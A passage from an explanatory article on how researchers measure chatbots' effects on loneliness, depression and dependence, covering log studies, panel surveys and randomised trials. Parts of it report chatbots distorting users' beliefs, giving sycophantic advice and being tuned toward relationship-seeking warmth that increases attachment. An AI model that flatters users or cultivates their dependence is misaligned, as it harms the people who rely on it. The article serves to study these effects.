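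The people giving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will click thumbs down over broken code, and personal conversations will make up more of the remaining ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations. The rise is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that Claude was doing more harm to the average user.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. When there were signs that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, approval fell well below average. But people who seemed to have taken on a false belief still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. A company that relies on complaints will therefore miss these cases.

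Companies also use human preferences to train models, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether such training could make the problem worse. They used a program that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among Claude's replies to 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. This suggests that ordinary preference training neither causes the problem nor fixes it.

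### Why most flags for a rare harm can be wrong

When a harm is rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 conversations, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
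| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. If the company published the number of flags as its estimate, it would report 1 harmful conversation in 92, nearly eleven times the true rate.

Researchers can correct the count by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Suppose they pick 500 at random and find that 41, or 8.2%, are harmful. Applied to all 10,890 flags, that rate gives about 893 harmful conversations. The classifier also misses some. If it catches 90% of cases the researchers already know to be harmful, they divide 893 by 0.9 and get 992, close to the true 1,000. With a sample of only 500, the estimate could easily land anywhere between about 700 and 1,300 by chance, but that is still much closer to the truth than 10,890.

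Finding the missed cases directly is much harder, because there are only 100 among 989,110 unflagged conversations. A reader would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. Researchers usually have to test the classifier on harmful conversations they learned of elsewhere, such as from user complaints, and hope that these are typical.

There is also a formula that needs no reading of flagged conversations, provided that the classifier's error rates are known:

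true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), which is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. But when the harm is rare, the result is very sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If the researchers used a rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, they would get about 1 in 470, and if they used 1.1%, they would get a negative number.

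Anthropic's disempowerment study has this problem. A rate of 1 in 1,300 for severe reality distortion means about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the stronger model had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 by error. Nobody knows whether its error rate was that high. The researchers hand-checked 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales, and deliberately included extra cases that an earlier classifier had called severe. The model matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This shows that the model and the human broadly agree on what the scales mean, but the check included too few conversations, and too many severe ones, to show how often the model wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe.

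The researchers found some false alarms when they grouped the flagged conversations. One scale was meant to identify people who treat Claude as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master", but the model also flagged people who made Claude call *them* "Master". In a test on rated conversations, the screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. It seems reasonable to read "1 in 1,300" as "rare, but probably thousands of times a day across all chatbots". The same caution applies to the figures on users in distress that OpenAI published in October 2025.

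Better hand-checks would mean reading more private conversations, which these systems are designed to avoid. Anthropic's human raters read conversations that users had submitted as feedback or otherwise agreed to share, and OpenAI's read public ones. People who share conversations may differ from people who don't, so an error rate measured on one group may be wrong for the other. A company could ask a few hundred randomly chosen users with flagged conversations for permission to read them. Many would refuse, and some would be upset to learn that a program had flagged them, but checking the conversations of those who agreed would still be useful.

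### What is missing from the logs

A log contains only what people type or say to the chatbot. Nadia's would show an hour of friendly conversation every evening, but not the quiz nights she turned down, unless she mentioned them. Even the signs of regret in Anthropic's study came only from people who went back to Claude and told it what had happened. Someone who sent a Claude-written message, lost a friend over it and never opened Claude again would appear satisfied in the logs.

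Logs also tend to miss people who have deleted their accounts, including any who left because the chatbot had harmed them. A company's logs don't show use of rival products either, which can mislead researchers. If Nadia cut her time with Claude from an hour a night to ten minutes, Anthropic might conclude that she had found friends, when she had moved to a companion app that flirts with her.

Like the Economic Index, most log studies track conversations rather than people. In Anthropic's study of affective use, no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few heavy users didn't distort the results, but the researchers couldn't see whether anyone was becoming dependent. Phang and colleagues did link conversations to accounts, and found that emotional signs stayed level or declined for most power users but rose for a few. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something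 else in those people's lives had caused the rise.

Logs alone can rarely establish cause. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. Speaking aloud may lead people to express more emotion, or people who want company may prefer voice. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab therefore ran their randomised trial of voice and text alongside the log study.

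## Following the same users over months

Researchers can ask users about things that logs don't record. In a panel study, they ask the same people the same questions again some months later, so they can also see who has changed and whether someone like Nadia was already lonely before her nightly chats began.

A second questionnaire still can't separate causes that began together, such as Nadia's chats and her late shifts. It also can't show what happened between the two questionnaires, such as whether the long chats came before or after the loneliness. Monthly questionnaires would help with this second problem, though each extra round gives people another chance to drop out.

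### Anthropic's wellbeing study

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. The participants were active, paying users, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Most of the figures below come from a fuller Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026).

The questionnaire covered life satisfaction, how capable people felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships. Anthropic linked the answers to its records of how each person had used Claude, and interviewed hundreds of the respondents about their skills or relationships. In March, 70% of respondents said life was going well or very well, roughly the same share as the World Values Survey found among the public in the United States and worldwide.

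How much people used the Claude app was almost unrelated to all four scores, whether Anthropic measured minutes, active days, number of conversations or how long someone had been a user. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users didn't score significantly lower either, though those groups were small. Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life, but they may also earn more.

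It is easy to read too much into this result. The March survey included only active users, so it missed people who avoid chatbots and people who had quit. Anthropic also counted only time with Claude, not with other chatbots. Finally, Anthropic points out that an average can hide opposite effects. If heavy use cheers up a programmer and isolates a widower, the two effects may cancel out.

Wellbeing was more closely related to whether people used AI deliberately. Anthropic calls this intentionality and measures it with questions such as whether using AI is a considered choice and whether people feel in control of how much they use it. Intentionality correlated with self-knowledge at 0.36, relationships at 0.29, capability at 0.21 and life satisfaction at 0.17. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, so intentionality shares 13% of its variation with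 self-knowledge and only 3% with life satisfaction.

Some of this probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires. Some rate themselves highly on everything, and the links with capability and life satisfaction shrank when Anthropic adjusted for that. The strongest link is also between two rather similar things, since people who say they rely on their own judgement will naturally say they decide for themselves when to use AI. The link with relationships is more interesting, but it could run in either direction. Anthropic suggests that people who feel cut off from others may open the AI without thinking when they could have asked a friend. If so, encouraging them to use Claude more deliberately wouldn't make them less isolated.

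Only one of the four scores, felt capability, changed significantly between March and September. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, the same drop as if one person in eleven had gone down a full point and nobody else had changed. The largest fall, 0.12, was in agreement with a statement about building new skills and knowledge, so people may simply have felt that they were learning more slowly than before. Testing four unrelated scores at the usual 5% threshold gives at least one false alarm nearly one time in five, so somebody should repeat the result before relying on it much.

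Among people aged 18 to 24, the capability score fell by 0.27. 凤凰网 reports this as the fall for the single statement about new skills, but 虎嗅网 and *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) report it as the fall in the whole score. The second reading fits better because both of those sources say the fall was three times the average, and the average fall was 0.09.

Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the decline, and people whose use rose felt slightly more capable. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, and spending their first week among people who know more than they do could lower their scores. Surveying the same people again next March would help test this. Researchers can also randomise, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They assigned 625 ChatGPT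 users to give up AI for either fourteen days or one, so that both groups lived through the same weeks. Claude also changed between Anthropic's two surveys, becoming markedly less sycophantic.

### What people say in interviews

The interviews make the capability score harder to interpret. Of the 535 people who talked about their skills, 80% said they had gained or improved at least one, and 15% said at least one had got worse. Among those aged 18 to 24, 25% reported a decline, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. But people who reported a decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs.

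Anthropic's explanation is that people may have begun to count AI's abilities as part of their own. If so, asking people how capable they feel won't detect lost skill, and researchers will have to test them without the chatbot, as experiments on skill loss do.

In 578 interviews about relationships, 48% of people said that AI had not changed theirs. Another 10% used it to work through feelings or understand other people, while 7% had started turning to AI instead of asking someone for help, and 5% reported friction or distance. These shares include only effects that people had noticed.

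In December 2025, Anthropic had already run a much larger set of interviews for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in which an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Of these, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they hoped to get from it, and for 6% that step was emotional support. One South Korean user who lost a friend said it had been "a stupid choice" to talk to Claude instead of to the friend during a strained period.

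The interviewees were all active Claude users, the interviewer asked about their hopes first, and the company running the study built the interviewer, as ThePrint, an Indian news site, notes. Such interviews are good evidence of the kinds of things that happen to users, but not of how often they happen. Each person gave only one interview, so the interviews also can't show whether anyone changed.

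### The people who did not come back

Only 28% of Anthropic's March group answered in September. Nobody knows how the other 1,568 people changed, and they outnumber the rest by more than two to one. Suppose their felt capability rose by 0.05 while that of the people who returned fell by 0.09. The average change for the whole group would be:

0.28 × (−0.09) + 0.72 × 0.05 = −0.025 + 0.036 ≈ +0.01

The fall would become a very small rise. Other guesses about the missing people give quite different answers.

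| Change among the missing 72% | Average change for everyone |
|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0 | −0.03 |
| −0.09 | −0.09 |
| −0.20 | −0.17 |

A rise of only 0.035 among the missing would cancel out the fall. Researchers often compare the first-round answers of people who returned with those of people who didn't. This is useful, but it shows only whether the two groups started out alike, and they can still change differently afterwards. Unlike outside researchers, Anthropic could check its own records to see whether the missing people still use Claude. If most had cancelled their subscriptions, the 624 would be closer to a sample of satisfied customers.

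Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that Anthropic could fairly easily have used validated measures, and questioned whether its sample could represent anyone else. A validated measure is a questionnaire that researchers have already tested to see whether it measures what it should, and it usually comes with scores from other groups. Anthropic wrote its own questions. Readers can compare the life satisfaction answers with the World Values Survey, but they have no similar way to judge whether 4.12 for capability is high or low.

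Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest in a company studying its own users, but thought the findings plausible because they matched his own observations. The finding that time spent on Claude is unrelated to wellbeing suits Anthropic, but the company also published the unfavorable finding that wellbeing fell among its youngest users.

The most serious weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that its study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude and didn't test anyone's skills. Anthropic therefore can't tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both.

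### A year with Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented personas, including fictional characters, romantic partners and therapists. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of its American users and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. They asked how much the chatbots had become part of people's daily lives, whether people used them for company, and how much people confided in them. They also measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

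People who were heavily involved at the start tended to stay that way, and those who were still heavily involved a year later had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for how they had felt at the start. Early use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing. Its indirect effect, through continued use, was −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in any one person. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.)

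Zhang and colleagues think the chatbots displace human company, since heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse. This is plausible, but only the second survey measured time with others, alongside the later measures of chatbot use and wellbeing, so the evidence about timing is weaker than the study's length suggests. A man who became depressed in the eighth month, stopped going out and spent his evenings on Character.AI would produce the same pattern.

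The study also shows how attrition can change a group's average even when no individual changes. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return, so part of the drop comes from who came back. The researchers didn't rely on this comparison.

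Most of the missing participants could no longer be reached. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 60% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the remaining 478 or so, roughly nine in ten answered. To correct for the losses, the researchers estimated each person's chance of returning, partly from how many Prolific tasks they had completed, and adjusted the results for it. This helps with differences the researchers can model, but it can't recover what happened to people who left Prolific for a reason that also changed their wellbeing, such as a new job or a breakdown.

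### Depression and Reddit posts

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported study, surveyed 20,847 people only once each, in April and May 2025. The survey included the PHQ-9, a validated questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. Daily AI users scored about one point higher than people who never used AI, after adjustment for age, income, education and other background differences. People who used AI several times a day scored no worse than those who used it once a day, though we would expect them to score worse if each extra hour did harm.

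The odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher among daily users. Faisal reports this as "30 percent more likely", which overstates the difference. Among people who used AI less than daily, about 26% had at least moderate depression, so the odds were 26 to 74. Raising those odds by 30% gives a share of about 31%, a fifth higher than 26%.

Only personal use, not use for work or school, was associated with more symptoms of depression. The link was strongest among people aged 45 to 64 and wasn't significant among those aged 18 to 24, the group that draws the most public concern. Perlis and colleagues write that, because the survey had a single round, the results fit equally well with depression leading people to use more AI.

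Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, sought stronger evidence of cause and effect without running an experiment. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika", their character on the Replika companion app, and collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted in forums about ordinary chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who didn't post about AI at all.

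The researchers matched Replika users with others whose earlier posts were similar in activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, and compared how much each group changed. In an invented example, if posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among their matches, the researchers would attribute two of the three percentage points to Replika. The actual results were mixed. Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their language also showed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking.

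Matching accounts for differences visible in the earlier posts, but it would miss a divorce that led someone to start using Replika and to feel despair in the same week. The starting date is also the date of a person's first post in a forum, when they may already have been using the app for months. Joining a forum where strangers discuss their loneliness may make people write more openly about their own, even if they feel no worse.

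### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Measure of use | Link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | paying Claude users | activity in company records | almost none |
| Zhang and colleagues | US Character.AI users | questions on time, habit, attachment and confiding | slightly lower wellbeing |
| Perlis and colleagues | US adults | how often they used AI | more depressive symptoms among daily users |
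| Yuan and colleagues | Reddit users writing about Replika | first post in a Replika forum | mixed, with more language of loneliness and depression |

The most obvious difference is how people use the products. People use Claude largely for work, and that use is unlikely to replace time with friends. Many people use Character.AI and Replika to talk to a character, which is more likely to take up time they might otherwise have spent with someone.

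The studies also compare different groups of people. More than half of those Perlis and colleagues surveyed had never used AI, whereas all of Anthropic's participants were active users. Daily users could therefore be more depressed than people who never use AI, even if an extra hour of use makes no difference to depression among regular users.

Anthropic's records measure use in minutes. The Character.AI questionnaire also covers whether people would be sorry to lose the chatbots and feel out of touch without them, which comes close to measuring emotional dependence. It isn't surprising that its scores are more closely linked to feeling bad than minutes of use are.

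What people use chatbots for may also explain some of the disagreement. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, depressive symptoms were linked to what students used AI for but not to how often they used it. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company had slightly more. Those who used it for help with writing also had more symptoms, by a somewhat larger margin, so researchers shouldn't assume that only companionship matters. The link with writing may well arise because students who are already struggling need more help with their essays.

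## Experiments on loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

Surveys can't easily show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely. An experiment can separate the two because it assigns participants to conditions at random, but researchers first have to choose what to randomise.

Suppose Nadia volunteers for a trial. The researchers could give her either a warm chatbot or a businesslike one, to test a design choice that companies make. They could have her spend an hour with a chatbot or on word games, to test whether using the chatbot is a good way to spend the time. Or they could ask her to stop using chatbots for two weeks and see what changes. The results could differ without contradicting one another, because a warm chatbot might be no worse than a businesslike one even if both were worse than phoning a friend.

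### Changing the chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran their trial alongside the log study of voice mode. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The nine conditions combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). The researchers scored loneliness from 1 to 4, time with real people from 0 to 5, and both emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

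The first version of the paper reported that, compared with text, voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, though the advantage faded among heavy users. It also reported that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any condition, so it doesn't support the claim that talking aloud to a chatbot eases loneliness.

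The finding that held up is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but let participants choose how long to chat after the first five minutes. As with Nadia's late shifts, something else may explain both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may grow lonelier and also chat more, and adjusting for his loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for that. To test the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking half the participants to chat for five minutes and half for forty.

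The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so its main result fits equally well with all nine versions being harmless or doing the same amount of harm.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reanalysed the data from these 28 days and found that the daily chats shifted people's preferences towards discussing personal matters with AI and away from discussing them with humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. People who say they would rather talk to an AI have not necessarily stopped talking to friends and family, though the change in preference may come first.

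In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather describe an emotional experience to a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had wanted a human. Trials that assign chatbots to volunteers include many people who would never have chosen one for company, so the average result may be a poor guide to the effects on people like Nadia, who did choose one.

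### A dose of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled a chatbot's warmth much more precisely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings outsiders can alter, and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have had experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, called a steering vector, they made five versions of the chatbot, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

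They then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot best and found the most relationship-seeking version slightly excessive. On a 100-point scale, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warmer versions also left people in a slightly better mood after each chat, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

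People who had a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot were more attached to it. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and the gap widened over the four weeks rather than fading. Much of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. When the study finished, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

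Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one leads to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. These people weren't addicts, and some will have fitted the pattern by chance, because the study measured wanting by sadness at the end of a conversation, which participants rated only once a week.

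The dose made no detectable difference to lasting wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from −0.05 to 0.05. For loneliness and social connection combined, it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average effect of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation over a month.

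The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who spent the month on emotional conversations ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation with the AI, the policy group did better and the emotional group did about the same. The gap may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing policy more than harm from emotional conversations, though people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

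Companies usually train models on people's reactions to single replies, and a warm model has its biggest advantage in the first conversation. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that each year's releases were more relationship-seeking than the previous year's. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as a model given a dose of 0.3, and attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5.

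Flattery may be a bigger worry than warmth. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues gave people repeated sycophantic advice and found that it affected their satisfaction with their social lives. According to the study's title, human interaction came to feel more effortful and less satisfying.

### When people take the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tested what happens after people talk to a chatbot. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies.

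Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about topics such as gardening. The difference of 16 percentage points is more useful than the 75.6% figure alone. Giving the model access to people's personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people who had described very severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

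The conversations about problems briefly lowered wellbeing compared with the hobby chats, but made no lasting difference. On average, then, being offered advice did people no more good than chatting about hobbies. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of following the advice, because participants chose whether to follow it. Someone who takes a chatbot's suggestion to apply for a new job probably had more energy to begin with than someone who doesn't.

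The trial also can't show what bad advice does, because a program checked every reply before participants saw it and replaced those it flagged as harmful. This was the right way to treat volunteers. On review, the researchers found that 0.09% of the model's replies were potentially harmful, and without the filter about one participant in a hundred would have seen at least one.

### A chatbot against something else

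Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Word games are a sensible active control because they take the same time on the same phone and also involve words, but players don't confide in them. The researchers measured loneliness with a 20-question scale and social health with 18 questions about belonging and relationships. Neither measure changed significantly more in one group than in the other.

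Guingrich and Graziano did find that people who wanted company more were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and that people who saw it as humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. They propose that a desire for company leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, and that seeing a mind in it affects how they treat other people. This may be right, but they randomised only the activity, not how humanlike Replika seemed. The correlation might also arise because people who take the exercise seriously give high answers to both sets of questions. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning people to two versions of the app, one of which kept reminding users that it is a program.

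Researchers at the University of British Columbia had new students spend two weeks texting either a chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student every day, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot improved people's moods more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. But the students with human partners were the most likely to continue after the study ended. Part of their advantage may be that they had met someone at their own university, whom they could later meet for coffee.

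*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes the largest trial, which included 12,365 people according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they ended the month lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

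The dinners are the most persuasive part because people can count them, whereas a loneliness score depends partly on mood and on how someone reads the question. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to go out. If so, the chatbot may not be the whole cause, because the researchers asked people to talk about personal matters every day for a month, and a daily diary on the same subjects might also have made some of them brood. The trial had no diary group to test this, so it shows only the combined effect of using a chatbot and discussing personal matters every day. That is still a fair test of the advice to talk to AI about your life to feel less lonely.

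Other experiments have found benefits. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes studies in which 15-minute chats with a caring chatbot eased loneliness, including when people repeated them daily for a week. This is compatible with the French result, because someone can feel better after each conversation and still see less of their friends by the end of the month. The design of the product probably matters too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial in which a student wellbeing app raised positive feelings. The app's chatbot leads students into short exercises, so the benefit may come from the exercises.

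### Giving up AI for two weeks

When almost everyone in a group already uses chatbots, researchers can still randomise who stops. Zhao and colleagues chose people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They blocked 36 AI services with a browser extension and checked each ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell more among people who gave up AI for fourteen days than among those who gave it up for one day. In standard deviations of the starting scores, the difference was 0.10 during the break and 0.16 two weeks after it ended. If scores on a loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, the differences are 1 and 1.6 points. People on the long break also had more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours didn't change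 detectably.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, so the most likely explanation is that AI had replaced many small requests to other people. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. But only about 8% of those on the long break mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

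The main weakness is that participants knew they had given up AI for two weeks. Drug trials can avoid this problem through blinding, in which patients take identical pills and don't know who got the real one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could at least be unaware that colder or warmer versions existed. In this study, someone who had given up ChatGPT for a fortnight might expect to feel closer to people, look for signs of it, and report them. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by having the control group give up AI for a day, so that everyone had signed up for a break, but participants could still easily tell whether their break lasted one day or fourteen.

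One result suggests that expectations affected some answers. Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly. People may have cut down on other AI services, or they may have overestimated how much they had changed. But if they had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, they would probably have reported better moods too, and they didn't.

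The groups were also paid differently, with an $80 bonus for completing the fourteen-day break but only $5.71 for the single day. This may be why 86% of the fourteen-day group answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group. The researchers adjusted for the people who left and got similar results, but the extra $74 might also have reduced loneliness directly, for example by paying for a few evenings out. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that OpenAI helped fund the payments and had no role in the design or analysis.

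In a future trial, researchers could pay both groups the same and ask people before random assignment what they expect to happen. They could also collect evidence that depends less on participants' impressions, such as phone records of calls to friends, or ask a friend of each participant how often the two had met.

Even a perfect trial of giving up AI wouldn't show what would have happened if people had never started. If Nadia stops in June, her colleague may no longer be inviting her to the quiz, so the benefit of quitting could be smaller than the harm of starting. The benefit could also be larger if she goes out every night for two weeks because the break is new, and then the novelty wears off.

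### How many people a trial needs

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to notice in one person, but it can matter across a population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 10% of people need help. If everyone's loneliness rose by 0.1 standard deviations, nearly 12% would be lonely enough to need help.

Finding a difference this small takes a lot of people. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, four trials out of five will detect it at the usual 5% threshold. For two equal groups, the calculation is:

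people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the calculation divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone's loneliness before the trial, because most of the variation in final scores comes from differences that already existed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, the starting score accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. That leaves 36%, so each group needs 0.36 × 1,568, or about 560 people. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic over a month. In the first version of the MIT paper, each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with an extra 0.88 of a point at the end.

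These are the numbers of people who must finish the study. If a fifth drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 700 per group. If a quarter of the comparison group uses the chatbot anyway, a true difference of 0.1 is measured as 0.075, and about 1,000 per group must finish.

The table applies the same calculation to the trials. It assumes that random assignment split people evenly between conditions, and it uses the planned sample size for the French trial. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the registration for that trial, gives the same figure of 0.06.

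| Trial | Approximate people per group | Detectable difference (SD), final scores only | Detectable difference (SD), with starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika or word games | 90 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Zhao and colleagues, long or short break | 260 and 240 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fang and colleagues, voice or text | 330 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Luettgau and colleagues, problems or hobbies | 1,940 and 240 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
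| Kirk and colleagues, warm or cold | 720 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Fréget and colleagues, AI or usual life | 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The Replika trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues reported, so its null result is weak evidence that companion chatbots are harmless. The null result on warmth is much stronger. The French trial is large enough to detect effects too small to matter much to any one person, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction.

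Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect a difference of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. Their repeated surveys gave them more precision than the table suggests, but the p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. Small trials that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because a small effect reaches statistical significance only when chance makes it look bigger. I trust the direction of the result more than its exact size, because the French researchers, who added AI conversations instead of removing them, also found that more AI went with more loneliness.

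### From one month to several years

A month is long enough to see a habit form, a novelty wear off or people begin to eat alone more often, and to rule out large effects that appear quickly. But researchers can't simply extend the trends they find. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbot's lead in engagement fell by about 0.36 points per session on a 100-point scale. If that continued for a year of weekday sessions, the cold version would end up more than 80 points ahead, which is implausible. The decline must slow at some point, but four weeks of data don't show when.

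The small effect on loneliness in the first month may vanish if people adjust to chatbots, as they often do to a new routine. It may also grow, because friendships weaken slowly, and a friend will forgive a month of unanswered messages more easily than a year of them.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, while the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. This is consistent with effects building up over years. But people chose when to join ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ in other ways, such as working alone at a computer.

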